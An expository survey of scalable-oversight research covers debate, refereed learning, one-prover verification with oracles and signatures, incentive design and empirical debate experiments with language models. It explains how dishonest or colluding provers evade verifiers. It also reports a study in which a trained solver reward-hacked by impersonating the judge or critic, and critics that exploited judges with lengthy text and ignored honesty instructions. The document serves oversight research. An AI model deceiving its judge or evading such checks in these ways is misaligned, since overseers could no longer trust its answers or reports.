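If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. Each time the judge reads a bit, it can look in one of two places next, depending on the bit's value. A judge that reads ℓ bits can therefore look at fewer than 2^ℓ places across all possible debates, and these must include every input bit. Letting the judge toss coins and err up to a third of the time saves at most about three bits.

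Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE by reading O(log n) bits. The converse is almost true. Any problem the judge can decide by reading so few bits can be solved in polynomial space with the help of a polynomial-length hint that depends only on the length of the input.

For an input of a million bits, they estimate that the judge reads around 20 bits, which is log₂ n without the constant factor. If checking the debate takes a circuit with n² gates, their formula gives about 43 bits, which is still very little.

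These results assume the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find Alice's mistake. The transcript can also be very long, even though the judge reads almost none of it.

The lower bound also applies to refereed learning. Whether two models disagree on an odd or even number of inputs depends on all 2^d comparisons, so a learner must read at least d bits to find out. For 100-bit inputs, the learner must read at least 100 bits, while the messages in certifiable sum take up about 15 kilobytes.

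### Debaters who don't know the judge

All these debate protocols assume that the honest debater can predict how the judge will rule on a question. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its debaters know only that the judge belongs to a certain set of possible judges. In each round, one debater predicts the answer to a new yes-or-no question and argues for it, and the other responds. The debaters then see the judge's verdict on their arguments, but never the true answer. Lechner and colleagues count how many predictions are wrong.

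They find cases in which opposed debaters can't learn to answer correctly, while cooperating debaters learn after a constant number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters choose arguments and counterarguments together to learn as much as possible from each verdict.

One error by the judge can also lead to many mistakes by the debaters. For any constant m greater than 1, Lechner and colleagues construct problems on which cooperating debaters make at most m mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least on the order of m·j mistakes if the judge errs in j rounds. If m = 10 and the judge is wrong in 1% of rounds, the debaters could be wrong in about 10%, ignoring constant factors. By contrast, in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each prediction, the learner's error rate can approach the rate of wrong labels.

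Lechner and colleagues argue that learning should be central to the theory because an AI system's advantage over people probably lies in what it has learned rather than in raw computing power. Their example is AlphaFold, which seems to solve a computationally hard problem but has probably learned which cases occur in nature. With query delegation, an honest prover in refereed learning can run an experiment, whereas a debater would have to predict a person's judgment.

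## Checking without an honest opponent

Query delegation and debate both fail if the two provers lie together. For ordinary computations, a single untrusted prover is often enough. Sum-check, for example, needs only one, but the verifier has to know how to turn the function into a polynomial. The verifier can't do this if one step of the computation is "ask a doctor whether this patient is fit to work", because there is no formula for that step.

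In complexity theory, a proof method relativises if it still works when the computation can query an arbitrary oracle. Debate relativises, but sum-check doesn't. According to Chen and colleagues, the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute holds that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

### When every answer matters

*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) proved that no one-prover protocol can efficiently check every computation that uses an oracle. ROM stands for "random oracle model", in which the oracle's answers are independent coin tosses.

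"Refereed Learning" uses parity as its hard case, as Chang and colleagues did in an earlier result. Suppose a computation asks the oracle 1,000 yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yeses is odd or even. A dishonest prover can reverse the answer to one randomly chosen question and otherwise behave honestly. The verifier can't detect this unless it asks the oracle that question itself. If the verifier accepts an honest prover's claim at least 95% of the time and asks only 100 of the questions, it accepts the false claim at least 85% of the time. To reduce this to 5%, it has to ask at least 900.

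Chang and colleagues considered counts over exponentially many inputs. The newer result also covers computations that a real prover could carry out. Barbara and colleagues show that cryptography doesn't help, because cryptographic protocols assume that a dishonest prover lacks the computing power to break a code, and the dishonest prover here needs hardly more power than the honest one. They also prove that if the claim is that there is a secret t-bit string with certain oracle answers, the prover's messages must be at least on the order of t bits long.

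With a second, honest prover, the false answer is easy to expose, because that prover can say which of the 1,000 it is.

### Results that survive a few wrong answers

Chen and colleagues doubt that AI developers can count on having an honest opponent. Debate requires two models with the same abilities and a reason to argue against each other, and one of them has to be truthful. The researchers therefore looked for computations to which the impossibility result does not apply.

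One kind is a robust computation, which tolerates a share θ of wrong answers from the oracle. If a wrong answer changes which questions the computation asks next, the definition allows for that too. The simplest protocol for this case uses a hash tree, which lets the prover commit to a long list and later reveal single entries:

1. The prover runs the whole computation, records every question to the oracle with its answer, and sends the verifier the hash of this record.
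2. The prover shows that it knows a record with this hash, and that the computation asks exactly the recorded questions and reaches the claimed result if the recorded answers are right. This step doesn't involve the oracle, so a standard one-prover protocol from 1992 can handle it.
3. The verifier picks 2/θ entries at random, and the prover reveals them.
4. The verifier puts these questions to the oracle and accepts if all the answers match.

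If more than a fraction θ of the recorded answers are false, the probability that every check misses them is at most e^(−2), or about 14%. If fewer are false, the result is still right. For θ = 1%, the verifier asks 200 questions, or 300 to lower this risk to 5%, whether the computation involved ten thousand questions or ten million.

Chen and colleagues also give versions that don't rely on a hash function. Without one, the prover hasn't fixed its record, so it could invent entries once it knows which ones the verifier wants. If no question depends on an earlier answer, the verifier can demand a proof that the questions are the right ones and get the answers from the oracle, so the prover has no entries to invent. If some questions do depend on earlier answers, the prover first sends checksums, built from error-correcting codes, that only one record close to the correct one can match. The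 verifier then works backwards from the last questions to the first. Both versions are secure against provers with unlimited computing power, but the verifier's work grows with θ times the total number of questions.

| Setting | Verifier's queries to the oracle | Secure against |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, no question depends on an earlier answer | order of log(1/β)/θ | any prover |
| Robust, questions in k successive levels | order of k·log(1/β)/θ, times logarithmic factors | any prover |
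| Robust, with a hash tree | 2/θ, for a failure probability below 1/2 | provers that can't break the hash |
| Low-degree oracle | 1 | provers that can't break the cryptography |

### How common robust computations are

To introduce their problem, Chen and colleagues describe an AI system that writes a legal contract in which every passage has to be right. This task isn't robust, because if one clause out of 1,000 is harmful, a single false answer about it makes a bad contract look good. The verifier has to check about 950 clauses to find the harmful one with 95% probability. If it checks only 300 and finds none harmful, it can conclude only that probably no more than 1% of the clauses are bad.

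They suggest that redundancy, such as taking majority answers, could make many tasks robust, but leave the details open. Redundancy protects against honest mistakes, which fall at random, but a liar can put all its false answers on the same question. Suppose nine people judge each clause and all nine would object to the harmful one. To reverse the majority, the prover has to falsify five of the 9,000 answers, which is less than one in 1,000. A verifier that checks single answers at random now has to check about 4,100 of them.

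Votes are more promising because the verifier can demand a larger majority than it needs. A majority vote is robust only if it isn't close, and the verifier may not know beforehand whether it is. If the verifier requires 5,101 yeses out of 10,000, and 300 checks make it confident that at most 100 answers are false, it can be confident that at least 5,001 people really said yes. However, this test also rejects a true majority of 5,050. In the original protocol, robustness matters only for false claims, because a prover with a true claim always passes, however close the vote.

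Debate has a similar limit when neither side can find the flaw. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice loses if her argument is too sensitive, and they note that a computation that tolerates a share θ of wrong answers has a sensitivity of at most about 1/θ. Their condition is less strict than requiring that tolerance, because Bob can check some answers more often than others. Suppose a claim depends on one key measurement and on a majority of 99 papers, 66 of which Alice lists in support. Changing the measurement alone reverses the conclusion, so the computation doesn't tolerate even 1% of wrong answers. But if Bob gives the measurement a weight of 1 and each listed paper a weight of 1/17, the sensitivity is only about 4.9. Alice can also choose her subclaims as the debate goes on, while Chen and colleagues' verifier needs a full description of the computation at the start. Chen and colleagues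 leave open how to handle tasks that nobody knows how to describe this way.

Work on the robust case has continued. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives new one-prover protocols for it, and *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) shows how to maintain certificates for a computation as it runs.

### Oracles that are polynomials

Chen and colleagues' other workaround handles any computation, even a parity, but only if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. The prover encodes its list of questions as a polynomial G, so that G(1) is the first question, G(2) the second, and so on, and encodes the answers as a second polynomial F. It commits to both and proves that the computation reaches the claimed result with these questions and answers. The verifier then picks a random point u, has the prover reveal G(u) and F(u), and asks the oracle the single question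 G(u) to check that the answer is F(u).

A single false answer makes F the wrong polynomial, and checking F at a random point almost always reveals this, as in sum-check. With a million questions, an oracle of degree 100 and a 128-bit field, a false answer goes undetected with probability below one in 10^30.

G(u) is almost never a real question that a doctor or a laboratory could answer. Chen and colleagues have in mind the low-degree extension of a database, such as a copy of the web. Computing one value of the extension generally takes the whole database, so the verifier needs somebody it trusts to do this.

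### An oracle that signs its answers

The dishonest prover in the parity example succeeds because it can make up an answer. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) uses digital signatures to prevent this. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

Each time the prover queries the oracle, it receives the answer and a signature on the query and answer. It then proves to the verifier that it has a record in which every signature is valid and the computation reaches the claimed result. Checking signatures is an ordinary computation, so one prover is enough. The verifier needs only the public key and never has to query the oracle. The method assumes collision-resistant hash functions and covers every computation of moderate length, robust or not.

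The signer could be tamper-resistant hardware for a database or an AI model, while a doctor or a laboratory could sign their own findings. The signer sees all the questions, and the verifier must trust it to sign only genuine answers and keep its key secret. The signer must also give the same answer when the prover repeats a question. Otherwise, a prover that consults people whose judgment varies could keep asking until it gets a favorable answer.

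### Why confidential data can't stay hidden

Chiesa and colleagues studied a privacy problem. Suppose a company claims that an AI system has designed a molecule that passes certain laboratory tests. A possible partner wants proof, but the molecule's structure is a trade secret. For ordinary computations, a zero-knowledge proof can convince the verifier that the claim is true without revealing anything else. Chiesa and colleagues prove that such proofs are impossible in general when the claim depends on an oracle, even if the verifier can run for as long as the original computation.

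Suppose a table has one row for each of 2^100 possible molecules and one column for each of 100 tests, and a coin toss decides each result. The company claims that some molecule passes all 100 tests. There is about a 37% chance that no such molecule exists. In that case, a dishonest company can pick a molecule at random, pretend that it passed every test, and otherwise follow the protocol. Unless the partner tests that molecule itself, it sees exactly what it would see if the molecule had passed. A partner that can reliably reject the false claim must therefore also test the molecule when the company is honest, and it can't do that without learning the molecule's structure.

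A second prover doesn't help. If both provers know the secret, the dishonest one can tell the verifier. If only one knows it, the verifier and the other prover together act as a single verifier, and the same argument applies.

When a laboratory signs the test results, the partner no longer has to run the tests, so the proof can hide the molecule, the questions and the results from the partner. The laboratory still sees the molecule.

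### Two nearly perfect models

None of these researchers applied their protocols to the choice between two models, and the reasoning below is not theirs. The earlier pair of yes-or-no models had losses of one and two in a million, with all inputs equally likely. A single prover could obtain the true answer for every input and count each model's mistakes, but it could make the two counts equal by falsifying only half a millionth of the answers. With θ at half a millionth, 2/θ is four million experiments, and a 5% risk requires about six million. A learner with no prover needs around ten million, so the robust protocol saves little. If the models differ on only one input, the answer for that input determines which model is better, so the learner has to check almost all the answers.

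The comparison is robust once the learner has random members of the disagreement set S. In a sample of 500, one model is expected to make 333 mistakes and the other 167. A prover would have to falsify at least 83 labels to hide this difference, and checking 17 randomly chosen labels by experiment would catch a false one with 95% probability. So one prover can do the labelling if the learner runs 17 experiments instead of one.

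In this example, the learner can find the 500 inputs without help by running both models on about 170 million random inputs, which is feasible if the models take little compute. The second prover becomes hard to replace when S is too rare to find by random sampling. If S has weight 2^−60, the learner needs a certifiable sum, and a change on a single input can change the number of disagreements.

The other workarounds don't solve this problem. A black-box model accepts only actual inputs, so the learner can't query it as a polynomial. Signatures would work on a small scale. If trusted hardware ran both models and signed their answers, a single prover could prove the exact number of disagreements. It would have to collect about two billion signed answers for 30-bit inputs and about 2^101 for 100-bit inputs, and the latter is far beyond the computations that the theorem covers. With certifiable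 sum, a prover that knows the models' structure can avoid most of this work, as it can when they are juntas.

### What the verifier has to trust

| Approach | What has to be true | Verifier's queries to the ground truth or other oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Query delegation with two provers | one prover is honest and makes no errors, and the oracle always gives the same answer | at most 1 |
| Li and colleagues' debate | one debater is honest, and the argument isn't too sensitive | 1 per debate, in many debates |
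| One prover, robust computation | the result survives a share θ of wrong answers, and nobody can break the hash | 2/θ |
| One prover, low-degree oracle | somebody trustworthy can evaluate the polynomial at any point | 1 |
| One prover, signed oracle | the signer is honest and keeps its key secret | none |

The kinds of trust differ in whether there is evidence when they are misplaced. A laboratory that signs a false result leaves evidence, because anyone who obtains the signed statement can repeat the experiment. In query delegation, two provers that agree on a false label leave no evidence.

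A learner can reduce that risk by combining the methods. If it also runs 17 experiments on randomly chosen labels from the sample of 500, two provers that lie together have at most a 5% chance of hiding a 333-to-167 difference. The experiments check only the labels, so they don't reveal whether both provers lied about the size of S or which inputs belong to the sample.

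## Whether the honest prover wins

Spot checks on labels guard against provers that collude, but the assumption that one prover is honest can fail in other ways. A company or AI system can serve as the honest prover in Canetti and colleagues' protocols only if it aims to give true answers, knows what they are, can compute whatever the protocol requires, and has no agreement with the other prover to deceive the learner.

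### When part of the assumption fails

Suppose neither prover cares about the truth, but they haven't made a deal either. In the earlier certifiable sum example with three-bit inputs, the models differ on three inputs, one beginning with 0 and two beginning with 1. The claimant says they differ on four, two in each half. An honest challenger would pick the half beginning with 0, where the count is false. If the challenger picks the other half, the claimant can give true counts from then on, and the learner accepts the total of four. With 100-bit inputs, one such choice in 100 rounds is enough for the claimant to get a false total accepted.

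A learner can sometimes detect that neither prover followed the protocol if it runs the protocol in both directions to the end. When one prover is honest, its total always passes and any different total fails. So if both totals fail, or if two different totals pass, neither prover was honest.

A mistake that both provers share leaves no such trace. Suppose both provers are sincere but have overlooked that the models differ on 111. The claimant says there are two differences, one in each half. The challenger finds nothing wrong, so in every round it names the half that begins with 0, as instructed. The learner ends up at 000, confirms that the models agree there, and accepts the wrong total. Whenever the provers agree, the learner queries the all-zeros input, regardless of where the overlooked difference is.

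Query delegation has the same weakness. If two laboratories use the same faulty test, their labels match and the learner never runs an experiment. With yes-or-no answers and ε = 0.1, a model that barely violates the guarantee is wrong on about 52.4% of the disagreement set. If 2.4% of the labels there are false and all of them favour that model, the comparison becomes a tie. In an extreme case, both laboratories might save money by replacing the experiment with the same prediction program, and a candidate model trained to imitate that program would look perfect.

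Two laboratories that use different methods are safer than two that use the same method, even if each is just as error-prone, because their mistakes mostly show up as disagreements that the learner can check.

A sincere prover that knows the right method can still make mistakes. If an honest laboratory mislabels one protein in 1,000 and the comparison takes 2,600 labels, the laboratory has about a 93% chance of making at least one mistake. A dishonest prover can answer truthfully until then. The learner checks the disputed label, finds the honest laboratory wrong, and takes every later label from the dishonest prover. That prover needs to falsify only about 62 of them to reverse a narrow result.

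The learner can prevent this by checking every disagreement and dropping a prover only after it has lost, say, 20 checks. The honest laboratory would almost never lose that many, since it makes between two and three mistakes on average. The liar can tell at most 20 lies before the learner drops it. This repair is not in Canetti and colleagues' paper, and it takes a little over 20 experiments instead of one.

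Certifiable sum has no comparable repair, because both the claimant and the challenger need exact counts.

Collusion defeats both protocols, and refereed delegation has the same limit. Arun and colleagues note that if every server is dishonest and each reports a different result, their referee exposes all but one and accepts that one's wrong result. Two copies of the same AI model may defeat the protocols without colluding, since they are likely to make the same mistakes.

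### Competition instead of honesty

Canetti and colleagues suggest that a contest that only one prover can win could replace the assumption that one of them is honest. They write that refereed learning protocols "often seem to preserve their guarantees" when both provers are strategic and have opposite goals.

For the choice between two models, a short argument that the paper doesn't spell out supports this. Suppose each prover built one of the models and cares only about having it chosen, and the worse model's loss is outside the permitted bound. If the better model's owner follows the protocol, the learner chooses that model with probability at least 1 − β, whatever the rival does. Neither prover can gain by changing its strategy alone in an equilibrium, so the better model's owner must win with at least that probability in any equilibrium. Otherwise, it could do better by following the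 protocol.

Here only the company with the better model needs to follow the protocol, and doing so is in its interest. Under the original assumption, a company might have to tell the truth even when that loses it the contract. The company with the better model must still know the truth and be able to compute the answers, the contract must be worth more than the work, and the rival must not be able to pay it to lose.

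The owner of the worse model has no such reason to be truthful. It loses to an honest rival whether it lies or not, so it may as well lie in case the rival makes a mistake. In a footnote, Canetti and colleagues propose giving a prover a large reward when the learner adopts its model or when it exposes an inconsistency in its rival's answers, and a harsh penalty when its rival exposes one in its own answers. (The printed footnote penalizes the prover that exposes the inconsistency, which must be an error.) They argue that provers would then offer the best model they can and avoid any inconsistency that a rival could demonstrate. The footnote gives no amounts or proof.

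A multiplicative guarantee gives developers more reason than an additive one to improve a nearly perfect model, but it doesn't reward every improvement. If the two models' losses are within a factor of 1+ε of each other, the learner may choose either model.

As evidence from practice, Canetti and colleagues report that competing, strategic provers use a protocol for refereed delegation commercially. They cite the paper on Verde, a dispute system for neural networks by Arun and colleagues, most of whom work at Gensyn AI. That paper's introduction says the method "could be used" for auditing and decentralised training, and its guarantee still assumes one honest server. Commercial use shows that people will rely on such a system, but not how often provers lie or how often others catch them.

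### Checkers with nothing to find

In certifiable sum, a challenger can name the half that begins with 0 every time without computing anything, and nobody will notice as long as the claimant is truthful.

The dishonest prover can then pass the second run too, when the provers swap roles, by repeating the total and partial totals it has just heard. The honest prover finds nothing false and names the half that begins with 0 in every round. The learner therefore follows the same path as before, and the copied figures pass. To prevent this, the learner can have both provers commit to their totals before either sees the other's. Arun and colleagues' servers can likewise commit to their outputs first.

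Commitments prevent copying, but they don't give a challenger a reason to search for lies. Suppose computing the true counts costs a challenger $1,000, and exposing a false total earns it $50,000. Checking is profitable only if more than 2% of totals are false. If claimants are always truthful, challengers stop checking, and then lying becomes profitable. Game theorists call this an inspection game, and designers of blockchain dispute systems call it the verifier's dilemma.

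If a claimant gains $20,000 from an undetected lie and loses $80,000 when caught, the game has an equilibrium in which claimants lie 2% of the time and challengers check 20% of the time. About 1.6% of all totals are then undetected lies.

Raising the penalty doesn't reduce lying. If a caught liar loses $380,000, challengers need to check only 5% of the time to keep claimants indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Claimants still lie 2% of the time, and undetected lies rise to 1.9% of claims. Raising the challenger's reward to $500,000 does reduce lying, to 0.2% of the time. Harsh penalties are therefore most useful if the challenger receives the money.

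The learner could also plant errors. If it secretly has claimants state a false total in 3% of runs, a challenger that always checks earns an average of $1,500 per run from the planted errors alone, which is more than the $1,000 it spends on checking. The learner must pay these rewards and repeat the affected runs, so it ends up paying for the checking.

Rewards for exposing a rival also make collusion less stable. If two provers agree to give the same false label, either can collect the other's penalty by telling the truth. This works less well if they expect to meet again and can punish a betrayal. It doesn't work at all if one company secretly owns both provers, since the penalty and the reward then cancel out.

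### Honesty against any opponent, or against a known one

A strategy is dominant if it is at least as good as any other, whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues prove that honest play is dominant in their sensitivity-based debate. Certifiable sum comes close to the same guarantee, because an honest claimant always passes and an honest challenger exposes every false total.

A Stackelberg equilibrium is a weaker result than a strategy that works against every opponent. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy, knowing that the other, the follower, will observe it and pick the best response. In rock-paper-scissors, the follower can always win because it sees the leader's move first, but no single move works against every opponent.

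Prover-estimator debate has this weaker kind of guarantee, with Alice (the prover) as the leader and Bob (the estimator) as the follower. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct Bob's strategy by repeatedly playing Alice against herself, which works only once her strategy is fixed.

Alice's strategy keeps changing during training, so a Bob that has learned to beat an earlier Alice may lose to the current one, and the two can cycle through strategies as in rock-paper-scissors. When honesty is dominant, honest play remains a best strategy for each debater however the opponent changes. Li and colleagues state that dominant-strategy equilibria are "much more stable and tractable" in training, but their paper doesn't test this experimentally.

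Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers can tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has worked, because it falls below a known threshold if she can't support her answers properly. But her average payoff may be hard to measure precisely enough for this test. With k levels, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of only 1/ρ^(k+1), where ρ limits how sensitive her arguments may be. For ρ = 4 and five levels, this is 1/4,096. If payoffs typically vary by about 1 from debate to debate, measuring an average that precisely takes on the order of 17 million debates.

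In an interactive proof, the verifier is the natural leader, because its rules must withstand whatever a prover tries afterwards. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, prove a version of this for neural networks with a single prover. If the verifier is trained to do well on its worst input, not just on average, the approximate Stackelberg equilibria led by the verifier are exactly the valid proof systems. These equilibria are difficult to find. One standard method updates the prover much faster than the verifier, so that the prover can find its best response to each version of the verifier.

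### Training provers and verifiers

Hammond and Adam-Day also trained provers and verifiers under several protocols. In their larger experiment, the verifier had to decide whether a Python program met its specification. They took human solutions to programming problems and had a language model insert subtle bugs into half of them, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o played the provers and the smaller GPT-4o-mini played the verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day fine-tuned both models over eight rounds on transcripts of earlier interactions.

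All the protocols improved accuracy over a verifier trained alone. Two protocols gained the most, around 11%, one with a single prover and the other with two cooperating provers. Debate gained less, partly because its verifier learned to reject too many correct programs. When Hammond and Adam-Day changed the training to correct for this, debate did particularly well at reducing the number of programs the verifier got wrong in all ten attempts. The change also made the verifier trained alone much more accurate, so much of the protocols' original advantage may have come from the training method. Hammond and Adam-Day didn't use the slower, more exact methods their theory calls for, and they warn that their results don't guarantee safety.

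In a smaller experiment, the verifier had to tell whether two graphs of about ten points had the same structure. With one prover, it learned to recognise matching graphs almost perfectly, while debate brought no improvement. The task has a simple one-prover solution, in which the verifier picks a point in one graph and the prover has to find its counterpart in the other. So a second, opposed prover doesn't always help in practice, even though it makes more problems solvable in theory.

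Merlin-Arthur classifiers use a deceptive prover to keep a helpful one informative. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022), Wäldchen and colleagues train a classifier called Arthur that receives only a small part of each input, such as a few patches of an image. The helpful prover, Merlin, picks a part that should help Arthur classify the input correctly, and the deceptive prover, Morgana, picks one that should mislead it. Arthur can also answer "don't know".

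Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could develop a private code, such as a patch of sky for every dog and a patch of grass for every cat. Arthur would then classify every image correctly, although the patches reveal nothing about the animals. Morgana can break this code by showing Arthur a patch of sky from a picture of a cat. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (2023) explains that developers can measure how often Merlin succeeds and Morgana fails on test data, and use these two rates to calculate a lower bound on how informative Merlin's choices are. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) extends the method from parts of an image to learned concepts.

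A prover and a verifier that learn together can end up colluding through a private code. In refereed learning, the learner's rules are fixed in advance, so there is no such code to learn. Measured success against Morgana, the deceptive prover, depends on how well she was trained, and a stronger deceiver might still find a patch that fools Arthur, the verifier.

### Debates between language models

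The early experiments on debate gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes the usual design. The debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and can show the judge verified quotations from it. The judge hasn't read the story and must choose between two answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate between people helped such judges more than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues reported a similar benefit with language models in 2024.

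When Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) let judges see the same information as the debaters, debate still did better than consultancy, but judges didn't consistently do better with debate than when they answered the question directly. The earlier gains may therefore have come largely from revealing evidence. None of these three studies trained the debaters by reinforcement learning. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to debate in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), and judges became more accurate. The same kind of training didn't help in consultancy.

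Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the conditions under which a critic helps. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones. The last column shows the gain over a judge that heard only the proposer:

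| Task | Debaters | Judge | Problems the judge can solve alone | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 28.8% | 15.7 |

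Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs without a significant gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics problems and describes the condition for debate to help as a minimum level of ability for the judge.

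Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained debaters on a judge's verdicts. A Gemini model both solved competition-style mathematics problems and played the critic. A weaker Gemini model, kept fixed during training, judged whether each final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic received the rest.

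Without a critic, the solver learned to deceive the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it was impersonating the judge or the critic in about 90% of its solutions. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A solver trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. These figures come from three runs without a critic, four runs with a critic, and one run on the correct answers.

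Kenton and colleagues also tested whether instructions can make a prover honest. They told some critics to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that mattered. After training, these critics behaved like those told to find the strongest evidence against the solution. They rarely conceded and often quibbled over wording, because their reward depended on winning. Incentives also overrode instructions for solvers told to give wrong answers, who learned to solve the problems correctly.

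The critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing at length. It won almost every debate this way, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to between 50 and 150 words. In a separate test, the critic learned to recognise wrong solutions quite well when rewarded for matching the correct verdict, but it made only slow progress when rewarded for convincing the judge of that verdict. A prover that can identify the correct verdict can therefore still fail to convince the judge.

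Equilibrium problems were less visible. Kenton and colleagues played earlier and later versions of the solver and critic against each other and saw no clear sign that the two were adapting to each other in cycles, but they did reduce the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on questions about long texts. They designed the rewards to match the theory, but describe the outcome as a case of misaligned incentives.

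Human judges may benefit more from debate than weak AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known facts in science and technology. The five experiments involved 507 people. By design, about half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Consultancy had no significant effect.

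The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also had groups of AI judges discuss their verdicts. When all the judges in a group were copies of the same model, those in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer more often than those in an incorrect minority switched to the right one. Groups of different models showed the opposite pattern. Although this finding is about judges rather than provers, it is another reason to avoid relying on copies of one model.

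### What carries over to refereed learning

These experiments mostly measure persuasion on questions whose answers the researchers already know. Persuasion has no role in certifiable sum, where the learner only checks numbers, so a long critique or a solution that impersonates the judge wouldn't affect the outcome. The experiments also don't test whether a prover can count disagreements across 2^100 inputs, which is the prover's hardest task in refereed learning.

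Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that a trained prover will do what it is rewarded for even if it is instructed to be honest, so a developer would have to reward it for true totals and true labels. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that a second model is useful only if it has information the judge doesn't. The experiments by Kenton and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues used the same model on both sides, so they provide little evidence about whether provers with different training would catch each other's mistakes.

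Refereed learning seems to have no published implementation, and Canetti and colleagues' paper contains no experiments. The closest working systems, Quin and Verde, settle disputes about fully specified computations. Query delegation would be the easiest part to test with current language models. Two differently trained models could label programs as correct or faulty, and the learner could settle each disagreement by running a full set of tests. Running the same tests on programs where the models agree would show how often they share a mistake, which the learner most needs to know before relying on them.
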